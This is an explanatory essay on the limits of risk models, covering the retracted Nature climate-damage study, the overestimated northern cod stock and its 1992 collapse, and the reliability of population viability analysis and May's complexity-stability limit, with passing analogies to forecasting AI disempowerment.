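In August 2025, Tom Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang published a critique in *Nature*, which had also published the study. They repeated the analysis, leaving out one country at a time. Without Uzbekistan, the projected loss under high emissions fell from 19% to 6% in 2050 and from 62% to 23% in 2100. Leaving out any other country made little difference.

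The data showed Uzbekistan's output falling by almost 90% in 2000, and in some regions rising by more than 90% in 2010. In World Bank figures, however, the country's annual growth ranged from −0.2% to 7.7% over 40 years. *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025), from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, where the study was done, traces part of the problem to a currency conversion. The figures for 1995–1999 used market exchange rates instead of rates that adjust for local prices. The figures from 2000 onwards came from another source, so output appeared to change abruptly between the two.

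A small country can have this much influence because the usual way of fitting such a model minimises squared errors. If growth normally differs from its average by 3 percentage points, a false drop of 90 points is 30 times as large and counts 900 times as much, so the whole fitted relationship shifts to reduce that error. With 1,600 regions in the sample, few people would have expected one country to matter, and Hsiang called the result unintuitive.

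The test that exposed the error needed no new data. Before publication, one of the journal's reviewers had trouble believing such large losses, but approved the paper after an exchange with Kotz and colleagues. That doubt, a kind of check against earlier research, turned out to be worth following up.

In a second critique, Christof Schötz argued that the results were no longer statistically significant after a proper correction for correlation between regions. Regions in the same country share recessions, governments and currencies, so 1,600 regions do not provide 1,600 independent observations. In an extreme case, if the regions formed 80 groups of 20 and the regions in each group always moved together, there would be only 80 independent observations, and the margin of error would be about four and a half times as wide as if all 1,600 were independent. The same mistake of treating correlated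 outcomes as independent made pools of mortgages look safe.

### Correction and retraction

Kotz and colleagues accepted most of the criticism and revised the study. They corrected the Uzbek data and dropped growth figures calculated across a change of data source. They also added a term for long-run economic trends and allowed for correlation between regions within 500 km of each other.

| | Original | Revised |
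|---|---|---|
| Income loss by mid-century | 19% | 17% |
| Likely range | 11–29% | 6–31% |
| Annual damage | $38 trillion | $32 trillion |
| Damage compared with the cost of staying below 2 °C | 6 times | 5 times |
| Probability that high and low emissions lead to different losses by 2050 | 99% | 90% |

PIK's *Nature study on economic damages from climate change revised* (2025) said that the core findings held. Hsiang disagreed, telling the Daily Herald that science does not work by "changing the setup of an experiment to get the answer you want". Removing Uzbekistan alone had lowered the damage estimate to 6%, and the revision returned it to 17% only after changing the method as well as the data.

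PIK defended Kotz and colleagues, replying that each change answered a point the critics had raised and that leaving out Uzbekistan now gave a result within the revised range. Each change is sensible on its own, but the result isn't independent confirmation if researchers chose the changes after seeing the critics' figure. The revised range also starts at 6%, so it doesn't rule out that figure.

Schötz also objected to the revision, telling Retraction Watch (2025) that it still ignored strong correlations between distant regions in the same economic zone. Kotz and colleagues answered that the correlations faded with distance.

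They retracted the paper on 3 December 2025. Their *Retraction Note* (2025) calls the changes "too substantial for a correction". The central estimate had moved by less than two percentage points, so the fragility of the original result and its increased uncertainty mattered more to the retraction. They plan to submit a new version for peer review.

The error inflated the damage estimate, whereas most critics of DICE think its curve underestimates damage. Damage functions as a group therefore can't be treated as either a lower or an upper bound. The retraction also doesn't show that DICE is right. Even with Uzbekistan excluded, the estimated loss of 6% is more than four times the DICE loss at 2 °C, although the 6% covers only the effects of further warming.

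### Central banks after the retraction

The central banks' network, the NGFS, had responded cautiously to the critiques, telling users in a notice that the revision had "limited impacts on results". This was true of the central estimate but not of the range. After the retraction, NGFS (2025) kept the scenarios available, but told users to bear the retraction in mind when applying them and repeated that they were not forecasts. The retraction did not affect results that leave out the study's damage estimates, including the short-term scenarios and most figures on the cost of moving away from fossil fuels.

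The network also set up an independent scientific advisory committee and promised a new method for its next long-term scenarios, due at the end of 2026. By late October 2026, the NGFS had not listed the new scenarios among its recent publications. A bank still using the old ones had to decide for itself how far to trust their loss estimates.

A 2026 critique on the website of the Bank Policy Institute, an American banking group, argued that adding up the ten years of delayed effects without letting them fade probably exaggerates the damage, and that a model with fewer years would be better. This objection would apply even if the data were perfect. Banks have an interest in milder tests, though that doesn't make the objection wrong.

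The EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn’t broken* defends the study's approach and reports that the institute's own projections, from different data, match the study's in sign and order of magnitude. This is useful evidence that the losses are not just a product of Uzbek statistics. But 6% and 17% are arguably of the same order of magnitude, so the match doesn't help much in choosing between them.

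The review *Assessing socioeconomic risks of climate change through integrated modelling* (Chang, Mi and colleagues, January 2026) still lists the treatment of uncertainty, the pricing of damage and long-term economic effects among the field's main problems. It recommends combining integrated assessment models with estimates from weather records. The Grantham Research Institute's *Comprehensive national climate damage assessments framework applied to the UK* describes existing estimates as "fragmented, incomplete and deeply uncertain" and develops a method for valuing a wider range of climate risks one country at a time.

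## Stock assessments and the collapse of northern cod

Unlike economists estimating the damage from future warming, Canadian government scientists had new data on northern cod every year, but still overestimated the stock for much of the 1980s. The government let boats catch too many fish, and in July 1992 it had to close a fishery that had supported about 31,000 jobs.

Northern cod are the Atlantic cod that live off southern Labrador and eastern Newfoundland. People fished them for centuries without obvious harm until fleets of large foreign trawlers arrived. Catches peaked at about 800,000 tonnes in 1968, and the harvestable stock shrank by 82% between 1962 and 1977, according to Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador's *Cod Moratorium*. In 1977, Canada took control of fishing within 200 nautical miles of its coast and sharply reduced the foreign catch.

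The stock began to recover, but expectations grew faster. In 1982, a federal task force projected a quota of 400,000 tonnes by 1987, as Emery (1992) recounts in *The Northern Cod Crisis*. The quota never rose above the 266,000 tonnes it reached in 1984. From that year, the government aimed to let boats catch about 16% of the fishable stock annually, so the quota depended directly on scientists' estimate of the stock.

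### Working backwards from the catch

The scientists reconstructed the stock from catch records. Suppose boats caught 20 million four-year-old cod in one year, and 100 million cod of the same generation were alive at the start of the next. The number of four-year-olds at the start of the first year must cover the catch, the survivors and the fish that died naturally. Myers and Cadigan (1994), in *Was an increase in natural mortality responsible for the collapse*, give the formula:

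N = C·e^(m/2) + S·e^m

C is the catch, S is the number of survivors, and m is the rate of natural deaths. Assessors usually set m at 0.2, so about 18% of the fish would die each year even without fishing. In the example, N is about 144 million.

The method estimates past stocks much more accurately than the present one. If only 50 million fish had survived, N would be 83 million. An assessor who assumed 100 million survivors would therefore overestimate the survivors by 100%, but the previous year's fish by only 73%. The error is smaller still for earlier years, because the catch records account for more of each generation. But the quota depends on the fish alive now, and to estimate those the assessors needed an index, a measure that rises and falls with the size of the stock.

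Scientists assessing northern cod had two indices of the stock's size. One came from a government research vessel that surveyed the area each autumn by towing a net at sampled locations. The other was catch per unit of effort, such as the tonnes of cod that trawlers caught per hour of fishing. Commercial boats supplied far more data than the survey, but they were looking for fish and didn't sample the sea evenly.

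### Why catch rates can stay high

The simplest assumption is that the catch per hour is proportional to the number of fish. This would be reasonable if cod and boats were both spread evenly, but cod gather in dense shoals and skippers learn where to find them. As a stock shrinks, the remaining fish may occupy a smaller area but stay just as dense within it. Better sonar and navigation can also raise the catch rate without any increase in fish.

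A common way to represent this is:

U = q·N^β

U is the catch rate, N is the number of fish, and q is a constant. If β is 1, the catch rate is proportional to the number of fish. If β is below 1, the catch rate falls more slowly than the number of fish, a pattern fisheries scientists call hyperstability. The table shows what happens when 90% of the fish disappear.

| β | Fall in catch rate | Share of the stock that seems to remain |
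|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 68% | 32% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.3 | 50% | 50% |

With β at 0.3, an assessor who assumes proportionality will think there are five times as many fish as there are. Someone who knew β could correct for this, but the correction magnifies other errors. A catch rate that is 10% too high would make the estimated stock about 37% too high (1.1 to the power 1/0.3). Labour's share of income could be a similarly misleading measure of human influence, and a search for statistical signs of an approaching threshold would also be less reliable if it used such an index.

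In 1994, Jeffrey Hutchings and Ransom Myers argued that reliance on catch rates was one of two main reasons Canada overfished northern cod. They found that a power curve fitted the data better than a straight line. Carl Walters and Jean-Jacques Maguire made the same argument in 1996, with β between 0.4 and 0.5. They also suggested closing large areas to fishing, so that boats could take only a limited share of the stock even if the assessment was wrong.

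### The assessments from 1983 to 1992

*Commercial Catch Rate Data as an Index of Cod Abundance* (Murphy and Shelton, 1997) reviews how the assessors had used each index. The table combines this review with the quotas that Emery lists.

| Assessment | Index used | What happened to the estimate | Next quota (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1983 | Catch rates | Revised down in 1984 and 1985 | 266,000 |
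| 1984 | Both | Revised down sharply in 1985 | 266,000 |
| 1985 | Catch rates since 1977 | Later judged too high | 266,000 |
| 1986 | Both | Later judged too high | 256,000 |
| 1987 | Both, averaged | Revised down sharply in 1988 and 1989 | 266,000 |
| Early 1989 | Both, averaged | Confirmed in 1990 | 235,000 |
| 1990 | Both, by age of fish | Similar to 1989 | 190,000 |
| 1991 | Both, by age of fish | Revised down in 1992 | 185,000, then 120,000 |
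| June 1992 | Survey only | Later revised down again | Fishery closed |

The assessors explained their worst error in Baird, Bishop and Murphy's *Sudden Changes in the Perception of Stock Size and Reference Catch Levels*. The survey had always implied a smaller stock than the catch rates did, and the assessors had usually chosen a figure about halfway between, although they had no justification for weighting the two equally. The 1986 survey found far more cod than any earlier one, which brought the two indices close enough that they seemed to confirm each other.

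Such a large jump in one year should have seemed suspicious, because cod do not multiply that fast. But the water had been unusually cold in 1984 and 1985, and the assessors suspected that the survey had missed fish in those years, which made the 1986 figure easier to believe. In 1987, they estimated the stock of cod aged four or older at about 1.5 million tonnes. By 1990, they thought the true figure had been only about 60% of that. A quota meant to take 16% of the 1987 estimate would take about 27% of a stock that size.

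The catch rate had hardly changed between 1985 and 1986, so the 1987 mistake came mostly from the survey, which was generally the more cautious index. The survey had only nine years of data, so a single bad value could shift the whole estimate, much as Uzbekistan's data did in the study of climate damage.

### Warnings from the inshore fishery

Small-boat fishers near the coast had doubted the official view for years. Their catch fell from 113,000 tonnes in 1982 to 72,000 tonnes in 1986. In November 1986, a scientist named Winters told an official review in a working paper that assessors had overestimated the stock since the late 1970s, and blamed the poor inshore catches on overfishing.

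Winters was right that the estimates were too high but probably wrong about the trend. The working paper's corrected index showed the stock declining between 1983 and 1985, but Murphy and Shelton's reconstruction shows it growing to 1.6 times its 1980 size by 1985. Murphy and Shelton attribute the poor inshore catches to the small number of cod born in 1976 and 1977. Larger generations followed, and by 1990 the inshore catch was back to 113,000 tonnes.

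That recovery was also misleading. In Trinity Bay, trap catches rose between 1987 and 1990, but Murphy and Shelton estimate that fishers were putting in four to six times as much effort. The estimate relies on records from larger boats, which landed only a small part of the inshore catch. Even so, it suggests that total catches could be a worse guide to the stock than catch rates.

### Quotas after the correction

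In early 1989, the revised assessment implied a quota of 125,000 tonnes. The fisheries minister set it at 235,000 tonnes to "minimize job losses", expecting this to keep the stock at about its current size. Oceans North's *Will northern cod's past also be its future* (2019) notes that scientists recommended 125,000 tonnes again for 1990 and the government again set a much higher figure. In March 1990, an independent panel urged an immediate cut in fishing, but the minister refused to lower that year's quota further.

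Boats caught about 472,000 tonnes over the two years, including foreign catches outside the 200-mile limit. Keeping to the scientists' figure would have left about 222,000 tonnes more cod in the sea, before allowing for growth and natural deaths. That is at least twice the spawning stock assessors found in June 1992. Following the advice might not have prevented the collapse, but the decision to exceed the advised catch was separate from the errors in the count.

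The trawlers' catch rates rose between 1988 and 1990 while the stock was declining. But in 1991 the inshore fleet caught only about half of its allowance, and by early 1992 offshore boats were finding fewer and smaller fish. The estimate of harvestable cod fell by 500,000 tonnes between 1991 and 1992. In June 1992, assessors put the spawning stock at 72,000–110,000 tonnes, compared with 1.6 million tonnes 30 years earlier. Myers and Cadigan later estimated the 1992 spawning stock at 22,000 tonnes.

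Fisheries and Oceans Canada's later reconstruction, *Stock Assessment of Northern (2J3KL) Cod in 2006* (2006), confirms that the stock was recovering before the collapse. It estimates that cod aged three or older rose from about 500,000 tonnes in the late 1970s to just over 1 million tonnes in the mid-1980s, compared with about 3 million tonnes in the early 1960s. The assessors were right that the stock was growing, but they did not see how small it still was.

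### How much the catch rates were to blame

Murphy and Shelton reject the power curve, arguing that it mixes data from the foreign fleet before 1977 with data from the Canadian fleet afterwards. They say the Canadian data follow a straight line fairly well until about 1988. *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse*, a later reanalysis, concludes that catch rates did inflate some estimates but finds no evidence that assuming proportionality contributed significantly to the collapse.

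Murphy and Shelton worked for the department whose assessments they were defending, and Murphy had co-written the assessors' account. But their argument doesn't show that catch rates were a reliable measure of the stock. Under a fixed power curve, the catch rate still falls when the stock falls, only more slowly, whereas after 1988 it rose. Murphy and Shelton think it rose because the cod had crowded into a small area where trawlers could keep finding them, or because the boats had become more effective. Assessors can measure a stable curve and correct for it, but they couldn't have known from ten years of good agreement that the relationship was about to change.

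### Cold water or fishing

In 1992, some scientists suspected that the missing cod had died of natural causes. The winter of 1991 was very cold, and a sudden die-off would explain why the survey found so many fewer fish than the model predicted.

Myers and Cadigan tested this by adding extra natural deaths to the model. The extra deaths appeared significant if the model treated the survey's errors for different ages of fish as independent. But that version implied that the 1991 stock was three times as large as in the mid-1980s, which is not credible. If the net works badly one autumn, it will probably miss cod of every age. When they allowed for such shared errors, the evidence for a sudden rise in natural deaths in early 1991 disappeared.

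They also found that fishing was heavy enough to cause a collapse on its own. The death rate from fishing among older cod was above 1 in 1989 and 1990, and a rate of 1 would remove about 63% of them in a year if nothing else killed them. The cold of 1991 was not unusual for the period from 1800 to 1950, when the stock supported catches of about 200,000 tonnes a year. In the review *Spatial and temporal variation in the density of northern cod*, Hutchings (1996) called excessive fishing the "sole significant cause" of the collapse.

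A shortage of young fish is also an unlikely explanation. Myers, Hutchings and Barrowman examined six Canadian cod populations in *Why do fish stocks collapse?* and found no drop in the number of young fish available to replenish them. They calculated that they would almost certainly have detected a drop of 20%.

The evidence for natural deaths has since strengthened. The current model in Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026) estimates that the natural death rate rose from below 0.4 to a peak of 2.5 around 1992–94. At that rate, about 92% of the fish die each year. Capelin, a small fish that cod eat, collapsed in 1991, and the cod stock kept shrinking until 1995 although the main fishery had closed. Myers and Cadigan had found signs of more natural deaths after 1991 when they added data from 1993, but they distrusted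 the result because those data were poor and the model fitted them badly.

A model can count unrecorded catches as natural deaths, since both remove fish without appearing in the records. The current model allows for incomplete catch reports but can't entirely rule out this error. Cold water may also have affected the index. *Distribution shifts and overfishing the northern cod (Gadus morhua)* (Rose, deYoung and colleagues, 2000) found that the cod shifted south in the early 1990s, which could have helped to concentrate them.

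Both explanations can be true if fishing depleted the stock in the late 1980s and natural causes then killed much of what remained. The timing supports this, because Myers and Cadigan date the start of the decline to about 1985, several years before the estimated peak in natural deaths. The assessors could not have predicted a rise in natural deaths with a model that fixed the natural death rate, m, at 0.2. This uncertainty was structural, so more accurate catch rates would not have removed it.

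### The stock in 2026

The government lifted the moratorium in 2024. Fisheries and Oceans Canada estimates that the spawning stock weighed 542,000 tonnes at the start of 2026, with a 95% interval of 423,000–696,000 tonnes. This is 2.3 times the limit below which the department considers the stock critical. The "healthy" zone starts at twice the limit, and the department estimates a 70% probability that the stock is in that zone.

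Oceana Canada's *Improved Northern Cod Outlook Doesn’t Mean Recovery* objects that the new status results more from changed benchmarks than from more fish. The department partly agrees. It has lowered its estimate of the stock size that would support the largest sustainable catch, which also lowered both thresholds because they are fixed percentages of that size. It acknowledges that the stock's status has therefore tended to improve more than the change in biomass would justify. But its estimates of the spawning stock also rose by 60% between 2024 and 2026, so the changed benchmarks do not explain all of the improvement.

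The department overestimated the stock in the 1980s, but in 2025 it found that its model had been underestimating the spawning stock. It detected the underestimate with a kind of backtest, in which assessors rerun the model without the latest years of data and check whether the estimates consistently shift in one direction when they put those years back.

The department traced the problem to the tags that scientists attach to cod and that fishers return when they catch a tagged fish. Catches had risen but tag returns had not, so the tags implied less fishing than the catch records and surveys did. Leaving out the tag data from 2020 onward stabilized the estimates, but nobody yet knows why the returns stayed low. As in 1987, the assessors had to choose between two conflicting sources, although this time they have said openly that the solution is temporary.

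In June 2026, the government raised the quota by 55% (VOCM, *DFO says Northern Cod in ‘Healthy Zone,’ Quotas Increased in 2J-3KL*, 2026) to 59,000 tonnes (Forward, *In cod we trust*, 2026). If total catches are about 64,000 tonnes a year, the department's model gives a 44% chance that the spawning stock will be smaller in 2029 than in 2026, and a 5% chance that it will be back in the critical zone. These probabilities assume capelin stay about as plentiful as in 2024–26. The department says capelin numbers are hard to predict, but the projections do not directly include that uncertainty.

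## Extinction probabilities for species and food webs

The Canadian projections for northern cod end in 2029, but conservation biologists often need to know whether a species will still exist in 50 or 100 years. They estimate this with population viability analysis (PVA), which simulates a population many times with random good and bad years and counts how often it dies out. The result is a probability of permanent loss, which is closer to what people want to know about AI disempowerment than an estimate of fish numbers.

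The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which publishes the Red List of threatened species, accepts extinction probabilities as grounds for listing. Under its Criterion E, a species counts as Vulnerable if it has at least a 10% chance of going extinct within 100 years.

### Growth with good and bad years

The simplest version of PVA tracks the logarithm of population size, so a doubling and a halving are changes of equal size. Each year the logarithm changes by an average amount μ plus a random amount with standard deviation σ. If μ is 0.02 and σ is 0.2, the population typically grows by 2% a year, but swings of 20% in either direction are common.

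A population that shrinks by percentages never quite reaches zero in this model. Analysts therefore choose a threshold, such as one remaining animal, and count the population as extinct once it falls that far. If μ is positive, the chance that this ever happens is:

exp(−2μd/σ²)

Here d is the natural logarithm of the current population divided by the threshold. If μ is zero or negative, the population will eventually go extinct. Suppose the population is 100 times the threshold, so d is about 4.6. With μ at 0.02 and σ² at 0.04, the chance of extinction is exp(−4.6), or 1%.

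Random variation can shrink a population even when its yearly percentage changes average zero. A population that grows by 50% one year and shrinks by 50% the next ends up 25% smaller. In this model, the expected size of the population grows at a rate of μ + σ²/2. With σ² at 0.04 and μ at −0.01, every simulated population eventually dies out, but a few very lucky runs raise the average enough that the expected size grows by 1% a year.

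### What 25 years of counts can show

Analysts estimate μ from past counts. The best estimate is the logarithm of the last count minus the logarithm of the first, divided by the number of years between them. Counting the animals every month instead of every year improves the estimate of σ but not of μ, because the estimate of μ depends only on the first and last counts.

The standard error of the estimate of μ is σ divided by the square root of the number of years. For 25 years of counts and a σ of 0.2, this is 0.04. If the estimate is 0.02, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.06 to +0.10.

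| True μ | Chance of ever falling to the threshold | Chance within 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| −0.06 | 100% | 81% |
| 0 | 100% | 2% |
| 0.02 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.10 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10 billion |

The same 25 years of data are consistent with every row. With an estimate of 0.02, ruling out a μ of zero would take about 385 years of counts.

Ludwig (1996) argued in *Uncertainty and the Assessment of Extinction Probabilities* that assessments should allow for this uncertainty instead of simulating a single set of parameters. If all values of μ seemed equally likely beforehand, the count gives a 31% chance that μ is zero or negative, which would make eventual extinction certain. Averaging over all possible values gives a 35% chance of eventual extinction, compared with 1% for the best estimate alone. Coval and colleagues recommended the same kind of averaging for mortgage securities.

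In 1999, Ludwig asked whether estimating a probability of extinction was meaningful at all. A year later, John Fieberg and Stephen Ellner calculated that such estimates are reliable only for periods 10–20% as long as the record of population counts, according to *Confidence Intervals for Extinction Risk* (Hakoyama, 2025). No biologist has the 500 to 1,000 years of counts that a 100-year forecast would therefore need.

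### A test on 21 populations

Brook, O'Grady and colleagues reported a backtest with a much more encouraging result in *Predictive accuracy of population viability analysis in conservation biology* (2000). They used long, detailed records of 21 animal populations: 11 of mammals, eight of birds, one of reptiles and one of fish. They fitted models to the first half of each record and checked the predictions against the second half. The records averaged about 25 years, so most of the forecasts covered little more than a decade.

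Only one of the 21 populations went extinct, too few to test extinction probabilities directly, so Brook and colleagues tested the chance of quasi-extinction, a decline to a higher threshold. For each population, they used a PVA program to find the size it had, for example, a 50% chance of falling below. If the program was right, about half of the populations should have fallen below their thresholds. They repeated this for other probabilities and with five different programs.

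| Predicted chance of falling below the threshold | Populations expected to do so | Populations that did, across the five programs |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | About 19 | 16–19 |
| 50% | 10 or 11 | 8–11 |
| 10% | About 2 | 1–4 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and Brook and colleagues concluded that PVA was accurate enough for classifying and managing endangered species. The result deserves some weight because few methods used for banks or the climate have passed a test on data their designers had set aside.

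But 21 populations are too few to detect moderate errors. With one program, four populations fell below the 10% threshold when two were expected, and the difference was not statistically significant. The test could therefore have missed a program that underestimated the risk of a severe decline by half. For four of the five programs, slightly more populations fell below the threshold than expected, although Brook and colleagues found the predictions a little pessimistic overall. Testing five programs provides less evidence than five independent tests would, because all five made forecasts for the same animals from the same data.

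In *The use and abuse of population viability analysis*, Coulson, Mace and colleagues objected that the choice of populations had biased the result. Brook and colleagues had deliberately chosen populations with good data, while many endangered species are rare, hard to find and poorly studied. Coulson and colleagues argued that PVA can be accurate only if the data are extensive and reliable, and if birth and death rates either keep varying as they did before or change in ways that analysts can predict. Brook and colleagues acknowledged that their results might not apply where data were scarce, and that a lasting change in birth or death rates would make the predictions questionable.

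### Right on average, wrong about one population

Fieberg and Ellner's pessimism about individual forecasts is compatible with the result of the backtest, which measured calibration across many forecasts. Forecasts are calibrated if, for example, about 10% of the events given a 10% chance happen. Individual forecasts can still be far from the truth, because estimates that are too high can offset others that are too low.

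Suppose a population has no underlying trend, a σ of 0.2 and 12 years of counts. Its true chance of falling by half at some point in the next 12 years is about 32%. An analyst who knows σ but has to estimate μ from the counts will get an answer between 6% and 76% in four cases out of five. Over many such populations, however, the estimates would average about 36%, so a test that compared total declines with the total predicted would show very little error.

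Ellner and co-authors made this argument against the backtest in 2002, as Hakoyama recounts. They accepted that the predictions seemed unbiased across the 21 populations, but said the predictions for individual species were too imprecise to be useful in practice. Brook and co-authors replied that PVA was still the most transparent quantitative tool available.

Both points hold, but they matter to different users. An agency that funds the protection of 200 populations could use calibrated forecasts to predict roughly how many will decline, but a warden responsible for one population could not rely on its individual forecast. Humanity is in the warden's position with AI disempowerment because there is no large group of similar societies across which forecast errors could cancel out.

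Ranking options is easier than estimating a probability. In simulations by McCarthy (2003), the rank correlation between true and predicted 100-year extinction risks was 0.59 with ten years of data and 0.89 with 100 years. Ten years of data were enough to identify the best management decision 67–74% of the time. But as Brook and colleagues point out, deciding whether a measure to protect a species is worth the money requires knowing the size of the risk as well as the ranking.

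### When a short record is enough

The two sides later reached a partial agreement. In 2007, Elizabeth Holmes and co-authors had analysed more than 100 records of vertebrates, each 20 years long, and found many fairly narrow confidence intervals. Ellner, who had predicted wide ones, then worked with Holmes to explain the difference. Ellner and Holmes (2008), in *Commentary on Holmes et al. (2007)*, give a formula for the narrowest interval that a record can support:

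Φ(Φ⁻¹(P) ± 1.96·√(T/n))

P is the estimated risk, T is the length of the forecast, n is the length of the record, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which also appears in the mortgage formula. The table applies the formula above to four estimates.

| Estimated risk | 95% interval, forecast as long as the record | 95% interval, forecast a tenth as long |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5–97.5% | 27–73% |
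| 10% | 0.06–75% | 3–25% |
| 1% | 0–36% | 0.2–4% |
| 0.01% | 0–4% | 0–0.1% |

An extinction probability near the middle of the scale is almost uninformative unless the forecast is short, but a very low estimate can be informative even when the forecast is as long as the record. The vertebrates in the 2007 study mostly had very low or very high risks because their numbers varied little from year to year, with a median σ of 0.08. The studies that found intervals too wide to be useful had typically used values of 0.3 to 0.7.

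If σ is 0.08 in the earlier example, 25 years of counts put μ between about −0.01 and +0.05. Even at the lower end, the chance of a hundredfold fall within a century is below 1 in 50,000. But the chance of such a fall ever happening could be anything from almost zero to 100%, because μ may be negative.

The formula assumes that analysts know σ and have counted every animal. In Hakoyama's simulations, intervals from this formula failed to contain the true risk 27% of the time on average, instead of the intended 5%. Hakoyama's own method, which allows for uncertainty about σ, had a failure rate of 5.3%. This method also confirms that 10 to 20 years of data can be enough to show that the 100-year risk is below 10% when the true risk is very low.

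*Can extinction risk be reliably estimated even with limited data?* (Hakoyama, 2026) applies the method to the Japanese eel, using harvest records from 1957 to 2020. The IUCN lists the eel as Endangered because its numbers have fallen, but the estimated extinction probabilities are far below the thresholds in Criterion E. The two assessments can differ this much because large populations take a long time to disappear. A population of a million animals that shrinks by 5% a year falls by 90% in about 45 years, but takes about 270 years to fall to one animal.

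Hakoyama concludes that listing species by their decline may produce false alarms. That conclusion is fair if the aim is to prevent extinction, but a fishery can collapse long before the species is in danger of extinction, as northern cod did. The narrow intervals also assume that the model is right and that growth will vary as it did in the past. Ellner and Holmes warn that projections of 25 to 100 years based only on such variation are generally problematic, because they leave out habitat loss, new predators, disease and rare catastrophes.

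PVAs can also overestimate extinction risk. Ferrer, García-Macía and colleagues (2025), in *How Accurate Are Population Predictions?*, checked a PVA that had predicted the complete extinction of a population of Egyptian vultures exposed to wind farms. The population still existed after the predicted extinction dates. One wrong prediction is little evidence about the accuracy of PVA in general.

### May's limit on complexity

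PVA usually treats one population at a time, although species eat, pollinate and compete with one another. In 1972, Robert May used a simple mathematical model to challenge many ecologists' belief that these connections helped keep ecosystems stable. He later drew on the same ideas in his work on banks.

May imagined a community of S species whose numbers are in balance, and asked whether it would return to that balance after a small disturbance. Each species regulates itself with a strength of 1, so that without any links its numbers would recover. Any species affects any other with probability C. The strength of each effect is random, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ, which here measures the strength of links and not the variation between years. When S is large, the community is almost certainly stable if:

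σ√(SC) < 1

and almost certainly unstable if the left-hand side is above 1. Each species receives about SC random pushes from the others. Because some are positive and some negative, they partly cancel, and their combined strength grows with the square root of their number. The community is stable as long as self-regulation is stronger than these combined pushes.

The rates at which disturbances grow or fade are the eigenvalues of the matrix of effects. For a large random matrix, these eigenvalues fill a circle in the complex plane with its centre at −1 and a radius of σ√(SC), as *Glassy features and complex dynamics in ecological systems* (2022) explains. A disturbance can grow only if the circle extends to the right of zero, which requires a radius above 1.

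Suppose each species affects a tenth of the others and σ is 0.5. A community of 30 species is then stable, because σ√(SC) is 0.87, but one of 50 is unstable, because σ√(SC) is 1.12. The limit is 40 species, where σ√(SC) equals 1. Doubling the share of species that each one affects would halve this limit to 20, and doubling the strength of the effects instead would cut it to 10.

Real ecosystems contain far more species than such calculations seem to allow, so they can't be random in the way May assumed. May knew this, and wanted the result to make ecologists look for the "devious strategies" (quoted in *Lecture notes on random matrix theory*, 2026) that keep nature stable. One answer is that the effects two species have on each other are related. If a prey species becomes more common, its predators multiply and reduce its numbers again, a feedback that stabilises the system. When two species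 help each other or compete, their effects on each other have the same sign, which reinforces disturbances.

*Stability Criteria for Complex Ecosystems* (2011) works out how much this matters. The last column below applies its conditions to the example above.

| Links between species | Condition for stability | Most species in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Random | σ√(SC) < 1 | 40 |
| Predator and prey | σ√(SC) < 2.75 | About 300 |
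| Mixture of mutual help and competition | σ√(SC) < 0.61 | About 15 |

The number and average strength of the links are the same in every row, but the limit varies twentyfold. An ecologist who knew only those two things could not tell whether a community of 100 species was stable. *Les Houches Lectures on Community Ecology* (2024) lists later versions that change other assumptions, so that species form separate modules, the strength of links depends on population sizes, or three or more species interact at once.

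May's condition also doesn't give the probability of a cascade. It shows whether small disturbances will grow, but not how many species will be lost if they do. A community that moves away from equilibrium might lose one species and then stabilize, or it might lose most of its species.

### Simulating extinctions that cause others

Ecologists use simulations to estimate how many species would disappear. A co-extinction occurs when the loss of one species causes the loss of another, as when a predator runs out of prey. Strona and Bradshaw (2022), in *Coextinctions dominate future vertebrate losses from climate and land use change*, modelled co-extinctions among land vertebrates worldwide. Because nobody has recorded which species eat which in most places, they filled a virtual Earth with invented species with traits like those of real ones.

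The model divides the land into cells of one degree of latitude by one degree of longitude and advances month by month from 2020 to 2100. In each cell, species form a food web. A species may disappear from a cell because the climate no longer suits it, people clear its habitat, newly arrived species outcompete it or its food dies out. Strona and Bradshaw ran the model 100 times for each of three emissions scenarios and compared the results with control runs in which extinctions could not spread through the food web.

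By 2100, the average cell had lost between 13% and 27% of its vertebrate species, depending on emissions. In the intermediate scenario, climate change directly caused 62% of local extinctions, and co-extinctions caused 20%. Co-extinctions increased the effect of the original extinctions by 34% for all vertebrates. The 184% increase given in the study's abstract covers only species higher in the food chain than plant-eaters and insect-eaters.

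The difference comes largely from an assumption that plants and insects never run out, so animals that can live on them cannot starve in the model, however many other species disappear. Strona and Bradshaw acknowledge that this may be too optimistic, since there is evidence that insects are declining. The 34% could therefore be too low, but the 184% does not apply to vertebrates as a whole.

Co-extinctions added least in the scenario with the highest emissions, increasing losses among all vertebrates by 18%, because climate change had already wiped out many of the species that would otherwise have starved. A strong common cause can thus make contagion look less important even as total losses rise, so the size of the contagion effect is a poor measure of overall danger.

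In another test, letting species adapt more often to the previous year's climate led to more extinctions in the long run. Adaptation helped them while conditions were steady but could leave them less able to cope with later change.

Strona and Bradshaw compared the model's starting map of diversity with the ranges of 21,143 real vertebrate species and found a correlation above 0.6 in every scenario. This suggests that the model puts roughly the right number of species in each place, but it doesn't test whether extinctions spread at the right rate. The margin of error on the 184%, about 11 percentage points, doesn't cover the possibility that the rules of the food web are wrong. Strona and Bradshaw say that the model cannot forecast Earth's future, and that its invented species can show local losses but not global extinctions.

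Testing directly how extinctions spread would require records of real ones. Strona and Bradshaw (2018) noted in *Co-extinctions annihilate planetary life during extreme environmental change* that such evidence is hard to obtain, even in well-known ecosystems.

Surviving species can also take over the roles of those that disappear. *Co‐Extinctions and Co‐Compensatory Species Responses to Climate Change Moderate Ecosystem Futures* (Williams, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) simulated this for worms, shellfish and other invertebrates on the floor of the Barents Sea, and measured how much the animals churn up the sediment, which is important to life on the seabed. Adding co-extinctions made this churning decline faster. The decline was smaller when other species could multiply or move in from nearby, but the results varied more because they depended on which species arrived.

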